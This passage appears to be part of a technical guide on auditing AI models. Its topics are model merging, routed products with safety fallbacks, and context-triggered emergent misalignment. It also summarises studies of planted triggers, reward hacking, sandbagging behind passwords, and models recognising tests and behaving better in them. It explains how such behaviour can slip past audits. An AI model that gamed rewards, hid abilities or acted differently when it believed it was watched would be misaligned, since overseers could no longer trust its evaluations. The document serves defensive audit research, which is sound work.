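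Merging can also dilute safety training gradually. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports mixing the instruction-trained versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their respective base models (the versions before that training) in varying proportions. As the share of the base model grew, scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, fell towards the base model's level of roughly 43–60%. Scores on the hazardous-knowledge test WMDP stayed nearly flat, at 60–62% for Qwen. The flat scores are limited reassurance, because WMDP doesn't test whether a model refuses to share what it knows.

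The same work argues that such a merge is inherently at least as safe as the base model and adds no new risk, since anyone can already download the base model. This is a reasonable argument about what the public can obtain, but it does not help a company whose customers expect the behaviour of the instruction-trained model. The claim that the merge is at least as safe as the base model also rests on experiments rather than a mathematical proof, and it does not extend to merges of two different specialised models.

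An automatic filter may miss some of the damage that merging does to a model's safety. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes a small but important set of failures on harmful and dual-use prompts after simple merging. Many of the replies scored below a toxicity classifier's threshold but had moved away from the safety-trained model's replies. The evidence for this shift comes partly from the paper's own measures of alignment, so an auditor should also have people read a sample of replies near the threshold.

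Some merging methods try to preserve safety training, for example by merging only selected layers. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) still lists preserving guardrails in medical merges as an open problem. It also warns that removing bias aggressively by merging often makes a model less fluent and capable, while a cautious merge may leave the safety problem in place. An auditor should therefore run the full set of safety and ability tests on the merged model's final weights, as for a new model, and use the original models' results mainly as a baseline.

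### Confining a capability to chosen weights

The earlier searches for experts that hold hazardous knowledge took place after training. A developer could instead decide before training which part of the model will hold that knowledge. Cloud and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2024 called gradient routing. In ordinary training, each example yields a gradient, which indicates how to change every weight to reduce the loss. Gradient routing applies only part of that change, and the example's label determines which part.

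A developer could reserve some neurons in every layer for virology. Only these neurons would learn from training documents labelled "virology", while other documents would train the rest of the network. The developer could then test the model with and without the reserved neurons and remove them before release. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) also aim to localise knowledge in a language model so that a developer can remove a capability.

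FlexOlmo works on a similar principle, with stricter separation. The data owner freezes the rest of the network, so private data can train only one expert and that expert's row of the router. FlexOlmo's labels are also unusually reliable because each document's owner decides which expert the document trains, whereas dangerous topics in web text are not labelled as cleanly.

Suppose a classifier finds 98% of the virology documents in a collection that contains a million of them. Under gradient routing, the other 20,000 train the ordinary weights. Filtering with the same classifier before training would miss the same 20,000. Gradient routing might still reduce their effect, because if the reserved neurons already predict virology well, a missed document produces a smaller error and so changes the ordinary weights less. An auditor should test this by adding known labelling errors to a smaller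 training run.

Even with perfect labels, a model may work out some virology from the general biology and chemistry that the developer wants to keep. Removing the reserved neurons can also harm unrelated abilities if the rest of the network has come to rely on their output. A low virology score after removal may only mean that the knowledge has become harder to elicit.

The best comparison is with a model of the same design that never saw the labelled documents. The auditor gives both models the same brief further training on virology. If the model with the deleted neurons recovers much faster than the other model learns, some of the knowledge remained elsewhere. This comparison takes a lot of compute for a large model, so developers would probably have to run it at a smaller scale and argue that the result carries over. *LACUNA* (2026) provides a related testbed for measuring how precisely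 unlearning methods locate the knowledge they are supposed to remove.

The method also cannot help an auditor who arrives after training, because the developer has to choose the weights and label the data beforehand.

### Which system a published figure describes

When a product routes requests among several models, a company publishing test results for it has to choose whether to test an individual model or the whole product. Readers can easily mistake one kind of result for the other.

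OpenAI described GPT-5, released in August 2025, as a system with a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router between them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router chooses a model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Smaller versions of both models take over once a user reaches a usage limit. The card focuses on the fast model, gpt-5-main, and the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, and reports their safety results separately.

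On jailbreak prompts about non-violent crime, gpt-5-main gave unsafe replies 6.6% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 0.5%. By the traffic-weighted formula, the routed product's rate could be anywhere between these two figures. If the router sent half of these prompts to each model, and each model's rate stayed the same on its half, the product's rate would be about 3.6%. Estimating the rate for ChatGPT therefore requires knowing how the router splits jailbreak prompts, rather than ordinary traffic, between the models.

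OpenAI also measured factual errors using prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. These prompts are closer to actual use, but a fast model that receives mostly easy questions may make fewer errors in the product than on a sample of all questions. An early experiment with real users found that sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement) was less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The experiment did not measure the complete system.

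The usage limit is also a routing rule, and it can change answers considerably. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, gpt-5-thinking without web access answered 55% correctly and 40% wrongly. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, which suggests it declined to answer about half. A user who asks the same question before and after reaching the limit may therefore test two different policies. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* says its benchmark figures use high reasoning effort, the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience.

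Two of Anthropic's 2026 models use a different form of routing. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, the two have identical weights. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners, while Fable 5 was for general use and had extra classifiers that detect requests about topics such as cybersecurity and biology. In the apps, a flagged request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user receives a notice. The programming interface blocks the request by default instead of rerouting it. Users therefore get a different system in the apps than in the programming interface, even though the weights and classifiers are the same.

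The table shows how far the figures for these products differ in what they describe.

| Published result | System that it describes |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 jailbreak results | One model at a time |
| GPT-5 errors on prompts like those in ChatGPT | One model at a time, on a mixture of all traffic |
| Fable 5's cybersecurity results, June 2026 | The routed system, which scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because of fallback |
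| Main behavioural audit of Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | One model |
| Audit of Fable 5.1 with fallback, September 2026 | The routed system |

Outside testers face the same choice. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked "Claude Fable 5 set to max effort with fallback to Claude Opus 4.8" four points above Opus 4.8 alone. The label makes clear that the score is for a combination of models.

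### When a safeguard hands over to another model

In its June launch post, Anthropic reasoned that Fable 5 would be about as aligned as Mythos 5 because they are the same underlying model. This inference holds when Fable 5 itself answers, but not when a classifier routes the conversation to Opus 4.8, which has different weights. Anthropic did not rely on the inference alone, since the June card also included audits with Fable 5's safeguards switched on.

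Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports an audit of the complete Fable 5.1 system, with all classifiers and fallbacks active. An investigator model held conversations with the system, and a judge model scored its behaviour. Opus 4.8 took over after cybersecurity blocks, and Opus 5 took over after blocks for biology or AI research. Anthropic found minor regressions on several measures. It attributes them to the less aligned behaviour of the fallback models, and adds that these models are also less able to give dangerous help.

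The explanation is plausible, and Anthropic's other results suggest that the regressions probably came from falling back to Opus 4.8. In the main audit, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Opus 5, so falling back to Opus 5 should have improved behaviour, if anything. Mythos 5.1 scored better than Mythos 5, which Anthropic had judged roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in its June card. The comparison with Opus 4.8 is tentative because Anthropic changed the audit between the two cards. The handover itself may also do harm, since the second model has to continue a conversation it did not begin.

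An average over all conversations cannot separate these explanations and may hide the size of the effect. If fallback occurred in one conversation in ten and the average score worsened by 0.1 on the ten-point scale, the conversations with fallback would have worsened by one point. The system audit used about 720 investigations for each model, compared with about 4,100 in the main audit, so its margins of error would be about 2.4 times as wide if the scores varied equally. Separate results for conversations with and without fallback would be more informative than the overall average.

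Soon after the launch, fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions in ordinary use, according to Anthropic. Tech Jack Solutions reports this figure, which nobody had independently verified. A random sample of sessions would therefore contain few cases of fallback, so an auditor who wants to study them has to look for them specifically.

Assessing separately built models requires records of which one answered. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* explains that a classifier's block and the model's own refusal both return the code "refusal", but a separate field identifies the classifier. A tester who counts only refusals would attribute the classifier's decisions to the model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a safeguard that was even harder to observe at launch, when Anthropic limited the model's help with developing rival language models without telling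 the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and then replaced the hidden limit with a visible fallback.

### How often routers choose the wrong model

Shi and colleagues' experiments show how much routing errors can lower a system's performance. In one alternative to FlexOlmo, they used a language model to classify each question as maths, code, general science or other, and sent the question to the corresponding model. They tried two classifiers with the same four models. The system's maths score was 41.5 with OLMo-2 as the classifier and only 21.5 with Llama 3.1. The maths model alone scored 50.4.

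The other three models scored between 6.0 and 13.1 on maths. If the misrouted questions were of average difficulty, the scores imply that the first classifier sent 76–80% of maths questions to the maths model and the second only 23–35%. Averaged over all subjects, the two systems scored 40.8 and 40.0, lower than the 42.5 from sending every question to the maths model. The classifiers were general-purpose models following a short prompt, and a router trained for the job may do much better. But testing only the four specialists would have given an auditor no reason to expect either result.

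*How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) introduces a benchmark for routing and argues that researchers need to analyse how routing affects safety and privacy as well as cost. Overall accuracy counts all routing errors equally, but some matter much more for safety than others. Sending an easy question to an expensive model wastes money, while sending a dangerous request to a model with weak safeguards can cause harm.

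Safety classifiers that catch more harmful requests also tend to flag more harmless ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that a new classifier blocked one technique for evading the model's safeguards in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. The 99% figure covers a single known technique, so it does not measure how well the classifier detects harmful requests in general. A complete assessment would also need the rate of false alarms and the behaviour of the model that receives the flagged requests. That model can also change. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes flagged biology requests going to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8.

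### A test plan for routed products

For example, a health service might have a general model and a medical one, and 1,000 requests in a sample of 10,000 might be medical. The auditor needs two tables. The first records where the router sends each kind of request. People label the requests by kind without seeing the router's choice.

| Kind of request | Sent to general model | Sent to medical model |
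|---|---|---|
| Medical (1,000) | 100 | 900 |
| Other (9,000) | 8,910 | 90 |

The second gives each model's failure rate on each kind of request.

| Kind of request | General model | Medical model |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 12% | 1% |
| Other | 0.5% | 4% |

The router is right 98.1% of the time, but it sends a tenth of medical requests to the general model instead of the medical model. The general model fails on 12 of those requests and the medical model fails on 9 of the rest, so misrouted requests account for more than half of the medical failures. The overall failure rate on medical requests is 2.1%, compared with 1% when the medical model is tested on its own.

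To fill in the tables and check them, the auditor can proceed as follows.

1. List every reason why the product might change models, including the difficulty of the question, a safety classifier, a usage limit and the user's own choice. Check each place where people can use the product, since the rules may differ.

2. Test each model on the requests that the router sends it. Record which model produced every answer and whether a refusal came from the model or a classifier.

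3. Test each model on requests meant for the others. The auditor can force the router to make these mistakes, which gives a large sample quickly. Requests that the router really misjudges may be unusual in other ways, such as a medical emergency described in slang, so the auditor should also collect and test as many of those as possible.

4. Measure the router's errors separately for each kind of request, with extra samples of the rare and dangerous ones. As with rarely used experts, about 300 independent cases without a mistake would support an error rate below 1%. Rewording the same requests shows how easily its decisions change.

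5. Test conversations that switch models partway through. Two models can answer a ten-turn conversation in 1,024 different orders, but only 18 of these contain exactly one switch, so those are a practical place to start. The auditor should compare a model continuing another's conversation with the same model continuing its own.

6. Run the complete product and compare its failure rate with the rate that the two tables predict. For single requests they should agree, within the margin of error. If the product does worse in long conversations, the handovers are a likely cause.

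As well as ordinary questions, the fifth step should include conversations in which the user repeats a request that the first model has just refused, and tasks that the first model has left half finished. The auditor should also check whether the second model receives the full conversation or a summary, and whether the conversation ever switches back to the first model.

Anthropic already measures something similar in one part of its behavioural audit, where the investigator writes harmful earlier turns in the tested model's voice and observes how the model continues. Mythos 5 was more susceptible to this than Opus 4.8, although their overall levels of misaligned behaviour were similar. This is an extreme case, since most handovers in a real product would involve harmless text. Still, the result suggests that two models with similar overall scores can react differently to a conversation they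 inherit.

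## Auditing behaviour that depends on context inside one network

A single network that behaves well in some contexts and badly in others has no separate parts to test. The auditor therefore has to find the border between good and bad behaviour by testing inputs on both sides of it.

### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests. The model also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues report that the share of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts resembled programming tasks.

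In a later experiment, Betley and colleagues produced a model that misbehaves only when a trigger is present. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions answered as Adolf Hitler might have answered them, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Each of the 90 questions asked for the answer to be placed between two unusual tags. The trained model normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well. When a prompt asked for the tags, it often took on the persona and became broadly misaligned, so an auditor who never used the tags would have missed this behaviour.

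Dubiński and colleagues asked whether common remedies for emergent misalignment remove it or only confine it to certain contexts. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. They then gave the model matched pairs of prompts. "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" never produced a misaligned answer, but the same sentence about a fishing trip did so 8.7% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness, the model scored as well as the original GPT-4o.

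They ran similar tests with insecure code. The table shows the average over eight questions unrelated to code, with and without a cue from the training data.

| Model and training | Cue | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat | Code template | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | Code template | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
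| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | Code template | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | Teaching purpose | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Code template | About 0.04% | 0.41% |

The first two rows are the most worrying for an auditor. Cutting the insecure code from 90% to 20% of the data barely changed the rate when the cue was present. Just a 10% share of harmless chat made the model appear harmless when the cue was absent.

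The last row is much weaker evidence. Three trained models each gave 100 answers to each of eight questions, so 0.41% is about ten misaligned answers, compared with about one without the cue. Later training on harmless chats removed nearly all of the misbehaviour in both contexts. The teaching result also varied between models, and GPT-4o reached only 0.3% with the same cue.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit bad training examples by changing its behaviour everywhere or only on inputs that resemble those examples. Harmless data counteracts the first change but not the second, because harmless chats contain no code templates. When such a cue is present, the misbehaviour is still broad. The model in the second row gives bad answers about wishes and money, not just bad code.

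### When a remedy supplies the trigger

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training examples so that the bad behaviour looks requested, which is meant to make the model less likely to generalise from it. For example, developers can train a model on insecure code under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" and leave that prompt out when people use the model.

Dubiński and colleagues found that this suppressed misalignment when the model had no system prompt. But harmless instructions, such as telling the model to be direct and honest, brought some of it back. The same instructions had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

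They also inoculated GPT-4.1 against the Hitler persona with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when the unusual tags were present. Inoculation worked in nine of ten training runs, and most of those nine models almost never gave that name. Restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also revived the persona. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0% to 90% across models that differed only in their random training seed. With a second inoculation prompt, only very similar instructions brought the persona back, but two prompts are too few to tell which outcome is typical.

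Anthropic reported a realistic version of the problem in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025). Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing the intended task, such as by making a program's tests pass without fixing the program. Models that learned to do this also became misaligned in other ways. According to Dubiński and colleagues, safety training on chat-style prompts then reduced misalignment to zero on chat-style evaluations. On some agentic evaluations, where the model works through a task with tools, up to 70% of the original misalignment remained. At 70%, a misbehaviour rate of 10% would have fallen only to 7%.

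Inoculation prompting reduced misalignment in Anthropic's experiments by 75–90%, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude. Dubiński and colleagues point out that those evaluations did not include the inoculation prompt, so the figure does not show whether the prompt had become a trigger. Anthropic's method may well leave a weaker trigger than theirs, because its models learned from their own outputs and wrote out their reasoning, both of which weakened the trigger in the smaller experiments. In one of these, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt 11.6% of the time after training on its own outputs and 21.6% after training on another model's. Nobody has yet tested this thoroughly with full reinforcement learning.

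Screening the training data for bad examples doesn't rule out the problem either. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on well-behaved examples increased misbehaviour in related contexts, across three pairs of training and test domains and four models. After training on privacy examples, Llama-3.2-3B misbehaved on 31.2% of privacy tests. Misbehaviour did not increase considerably on broad alignment benchmarks.

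### A test as a context

Signs that a model is being tested are also a context that can change its behaviour. If the model recognises an evaluation and behaves better during it, the results overstate how safe the model is in use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model read 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real chats and coding sessions. It answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation served a real need or was meant to test a model. The transcript's score was the share of answers that labelled it an evaluation.

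The AUROC, here the probability that an evaluation scored higher than a real conversation, ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. If the scores followed normal distributions of equal width, these values would mean that at most 69% and 81% of classifications, respectively, were correct. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best, so more recent models may well exceed 0.89.

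With 746 independent transcripts, the sampling error in AUROC would be about 0.02 to 0.03 either way, but the choice of method can matter more. Using one fixed set of questions for every model lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08. The wording of a question can also reverse the answer. On some coding and office tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never said "evaluation" when asked about the conversation's motive, but said it at least 89% of the time when asked about the conversation's origin.

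The real conversations cause a further problem because a model other than the tested one often wrote the replies. Li and colleagues found that the identity of that model explained 11% of the variation in scores. All the models they tested rated real conversations with Claude Opus as less test-like than those with GPT or Gemini models. Replacing the last few messages with the tested model's own writing did not remove the difference. An auditor who builds realistic tests from old logs should therefore use logs from the same model family as the tested model.

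These figures describe an ability. Li and colleagues did not measure whether models use it unprompted, but they cite some evidence that models do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being tested in up to a third of one set of runs, and the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so these rates are lower bounds on how often models recognise tests. In other studies they cite, strengthening or removing internal signals of test awareness changed models' safety-related behaviour.

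To illustrate how much this could distort an audit, suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the conversations it takes to be real and in none of those it takes to be tests. It recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of real conversations for tests. The audit would then find misbehaviour in 0.20 × 5% = 1% of tests, while users would meet it in 0.80 × 5% = 4% of real conversations. If the model recognised every test, the audit would find no misbehaviour.

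### Building a grid of contexts

An auditor can look for misbehaviour that depends on context by listing the ways contexts differ and testing combinations of them. The table gives six factors with three settings each.

| Factor | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Ordinary prose | A form with fields | A code template |
| Tools | None | Web search | Running code and editing files |
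| Language | English | Spanish | Both mixed |
| Length | One turn | Ten turns | A long document |
| User's role | Member of the public | Professional | Another program |
| Signs of testing | None | Ambiguous | Explicit |

There are 3⁶ = 729 combinations, or cells. If none of 300 replies in a cell fails, that supports a failure rate below 1% for that cell. Collecting 300 replies for every cell takes 218,700 replies.

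Most of that work is unnecessary if misbehaviour depends on only one or two settings. The six factors form 15 pairs with nine combinations each, so there are 135 pairs of settings to cover. Each test covers 15 of them at once. A covering array is a list of tests that includes every pair at least once, and for this grid 13 tests are enough. In the strings below, each letter gives the setting of one factor, in the order of the table:

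- CAAABA, ACAAAB, BACAAA, ABACAA, AABACA, AAABAC;
- CBBBAB, BCBBBA, ABCBBB, BABCBB, BBABCB, BBBABC;
- CCCCCC.

The first six strings are one pattern shifted one place at a time, and the next six swap A and B. Across the list, any two positions show all nine combinations. These tests need only 3,900 replies.

A set of only 13 tests can miss a trigger that needs three settings at once. The grid contains 540 combinations of three settings, and 13 tests can cover at most 260 of them. In this list, for example, a code template and tools for running code appear together only in the last test, which also has explicit signs of testing. A model that misbehaves in real coding work but not in obvious tests would therefore pass all 13. The auditor should add by hand the combinations that matter most in use.

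The fish recipes show a more basic limit, because none of the six factors would lead an auditor to ask about a fishing trip. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that anyone could guess such cues without knowing the training data, and they consider an exhaustive search impractical. They mention SURF, a tool that uses the structure of a model's later training data to look for unintended behaviour. An auditor with access to the training data has a considerable advantage.

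The procedure is then as follows.

1. List the factors from the product's real uses and from the training data. For each training set, note its subjects, formats and system prompts. Include any inoculation prompts, along with paraphrases and opposites of them.

2. Write each test question once and adapt it to every cell. Matched questions, like those about the road trip and the fishing trip, ensure that a difference between cells comes from the context and not from a harder question.

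3. Run the covering array and the cells added by hand. Run the same cells on the model from before fine-tuning, if it is available, because some formats may produce bad answers from any model.

4. Compare the cells before averaging. If one cell in 13 has a misbehaviour rate of 20% and the others have none, the average is 1.5%. In a coding product that sends half of its traffic to that cell, the real rate would be 10%. Look at individual questions too, since Dubiński and colleagues found misbehaviour on some questions peaking at intermediate amounts of bad data while the average rose steadily.

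5. Repeat any suspicious cell with new questions. Thirteen comparisons at the usual 5% threshold have about an even chance of producing at least one false alarm.

6. When a failure is confirmed, change one factor at a time back to a setting from a clean cell. The changes that stop the misbehaviour identify the trigger.

A sample of 300 replies would almost certainly include a misaligned answer if the rate were 8.7%, as in the fishing example. At 0.41%, the rate after training on 10,000 harmless chats, the chance falls to 71%. A grid with no misaligned answers therefore supports a claim only about the tested cells, and it can't rule out rates too low for the sample size to detect.

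### What internal evidence adds

Asking a model about itself is the easiest way to look beyond its ordinary answers, but its self-reports are unreliable. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models described themselves as misaligned, while others produced harmful answers but described themselves as aligned. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that smaller versions of GPT-4.1 rated themselves as less harmful after corrective training than before it, but their measured harmfulness stayed higher than those ratings suggested.

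Auditors can use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for a cause. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) compared a model's SAE features before and after fine-tuning and identified "misaligned persona" features that govern the behaviour. An auditor who has both versions of a model could make the same comparison in each cell of the grid. A comparison on ordinary text might miss a feature that becomes active only with a code template.

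Audits for hidden objectives test whether such tools help someone who does not know what to look for. Researchers plant a behaviour in a model, train it not to disclose that behaviour, and give the model to auditors. In a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found the planted tendency, which was to exploit flaws in a reward system.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 56 models with 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most replies, and others appear only in particular contexts. An automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour.

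| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied openings that the model continues as plain text | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts for which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings forced on the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated auditing program, Petri | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

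The best tools needed no access to the model's internals, but tools that did need it helped with some models. The latter raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the researchers planted the behaviour through documents describing it and used the milder training against confession. With the stronger training, they made the investigator slightly worse on average.

Two cases show why the averages differ so much. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific legislation. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with SAEs. SAEs did better because their features about regulation and government gave the investigator ideas for what to ask. Another model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. No internal tool helped the investigator find this. But when the investigator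 had the model write users' messages, the invented users often said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

The internal tools may have failed there partly because of how the researchers used them. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the SAEs on 50 general prompts, and a behaviour that appears only with Anthropic staff may leave little trace in prompts that mention no employer. Even when the tools find a relevant feature, the investigator may not follow it up. SAEs pointed to competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about code and puzzles.

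The success rates are not estimates for a real audit, because the investigator had ten guesses and knew that every model had a planted behaviour. A more capable investigator might also use the tools better. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was only 22.2%.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by including models that did not sandbag. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three did not sandbag but had distracting habits. After 160 hours, a second team had classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three that did not sandbag. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified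 two correctly.

Taylor and colleagues describe this as worse than chance, but coin tosses would get at most one of the five models right 19% of the time, so five models are too few to tell whether the team's methods were misleading or merely unhelpful. Probes of the models' activations correctly signalled deception in one sandbagging model, but they also raised false alarms when an innocent model had a habit such as using double negatives. Training on a single correct answer from the affected test restored the full ability of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved innocent models too, so it is better for measuring hidden ability than for proving that a model was hiding it. Models that sandbag for reasons of their own may also be harder to restore than models with a password.

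### Whether the behaviour falls within particular experts

In an MoE model, context-dependent misbehaviour might be physically localised if the trigger sent tokens to particular experts. No study appears to have tested this for misbehaviour that arose from ordinary training. The nearest evidence comes from *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, which reports planting a behaviour in OLMoE by freezing the experts and training only the routers to produce it in response to a trigger. The model produced the behaviour about 99.8% of the time. Masking the expert that the trigger favoured in each MoE layer reduced the rate to about 23%, and most of the change came from one expert in layer 2. Masking comparable experts had little effect.

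This is good causal evidence with a proper control, but the experiment allowed training to change only the routing. When training can also change the experts and attention layers, the behaviour may spread across all three. The routers also favoured the same expert for the trigger before they were trained, although the expert did not yet affect the output in that way.

Evidence from less artificial training is indirect. *Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models* reports less emergent misalignment in MoE models that use a smaller fraction of their experts. It compares three models from different developers, which would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six. The researchers also fine-tuned specific experts on misaligned data, but this can only show where training can put the behaviour, not where ordinary fine-tuning puts it. *Output Dilution* (2026) reports finding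 no experts that specialise in moral content, and therefore none that a developer could monitor or remove to control that content.

Other work suggests looking beyond experts. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that removing a small set of weights before fine-tuning reduced emergent misalignment, often even when the researchers chose the weights using a different kind of harmful data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, by their link to misalignment. Three of the five highest-ranked positions were the same in every fine-tuned model.

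An auditor could test this directly by putting a cue, such as the code template, in the system prompt, so that the user's question contains the same tokens with and without the cue. As in the restored-routing test for repairs, the auditor then forces those tokens to follow their clean-context routes while the cue is present. If the misbehaviour disappears while the model still follows the template competently, the misbehaviour depends on routing. If it remains, the auditor can replace the experts' outputs on those tokens with their clean-context outputs, one layer at a time, and then do the same with the attention layers.

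## Keeping an audit valid when inputs, weights or serving conditions change

A component audit describes specific weights running in specific software on specific inputs. An operator can change any of these afterwards, often without considering it a change to the model. Launching in a new country changes the inputs, a small fine-tune changes the weights, and moving to cheaper hardware changes the serving conditions.

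### New kinds of input

Suppose the shop starts serving customers in Spain. During the audit, one expert ran on 5% of English tokens, mostly numbers and dates. It runs on 15% of Spanish tokens, including many verb endings. Once a third of the tokens are Spanish, the expert's share of all tokens rises from 5% to 8.3%, and 60% of its input is Spanish text that nobody has tested it on. If it ran on only 5% of Spanish tokens, its share would stay at 5% and a usage log would look normal, even though a third of its input would be untested Spanish text.

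How much routing changes with language depends on the layer. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compared routing for English and other languages in four models and found that it generally differed most in the first and last layers and least in the middle. OLMoE, which handles few languages well, showed this pattern for French and Chinese but not for most other languages. Phi-3.5-MoE was also an exception, because its first layer used the same few experts for every language. Findings about middle-layer experts are therefore more likely to carry over to a new language, although the experts may still behave differently even when routing is similar.

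A change of subject in the input text can send a word the audit already covered to different experts. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) compared the routing of "apple" in everyday text and in text about coding. In gpt-oss-20b, the two contexts shared many experts in the first layer but fewer in later layers. In one of Ternovtsii's small research models, 86% of the experts that processed "bank" differed between a text about rivers and one about finance.

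A model may use different parts of the same expert for different subjects. Zhou and colleagues reasoned that if subjects differed only in their routing, an expert's neurons would have the same order of importance for every subject. They found less overlap between subjects than this would produce, especially among the most important neurons. An auditor who finds familiar routing on a new subject therefore still has to test the model's answers.

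No study appears to have measured how routing changes on very long inputs. An auditor could place the same passage at the start of a prompt and again after 100,000 tokens of other text, then compare which experts process it in each position.

### Calculating routing drift

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which can compare an expert's mix of inputs with the layer's, can also compare a layer's new routing distribution with its old one:

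D(new‖old) = Σ newᵢ ln (newᵢ / oldᵢ).

If the routing probabilities of three experts move from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, then

D = 0.4 ln(0.4/0.7) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.2) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ −0.22 + 0 + 0.55 = 0.33 nats.

Swapping the old and new distributions gives 0.25 nats, so an auditor has to state the direction. The divergence is also infinite if an expert that previously received nothing now receives something. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. It is 0.07 nats in this example and cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

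The auditor also has to decide what to compare. *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation* (2026) averages the router's probabilities within each document and then across documents, while *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* counts how often each expert runs. Either average can hide changes. If half the tokens move from expert 1 to expert 2 and the other half move the opposite way, the average stays the same, so the divergence is zero even though every token has changed expert.

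The auditor can avoid this on a fixed set of prompts by calculating the divergence for each token before averaging. Live traffic has no matching tokens, so the auditor can compare only the averages. An auditor needs both kinds of monitoring, because fixed prompts reveal changes in the weights or serving conditions and live traffic reveals changes in the inputs.

### Fine-tuning and safety routing drift

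*Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies how fine-tuning changes the routing of harmful requests. It defines safety routing drift as D(old‖new) at the last token of a harmful request, where "old" is the safety-trained model and "new" is the same model after fine-tuning.

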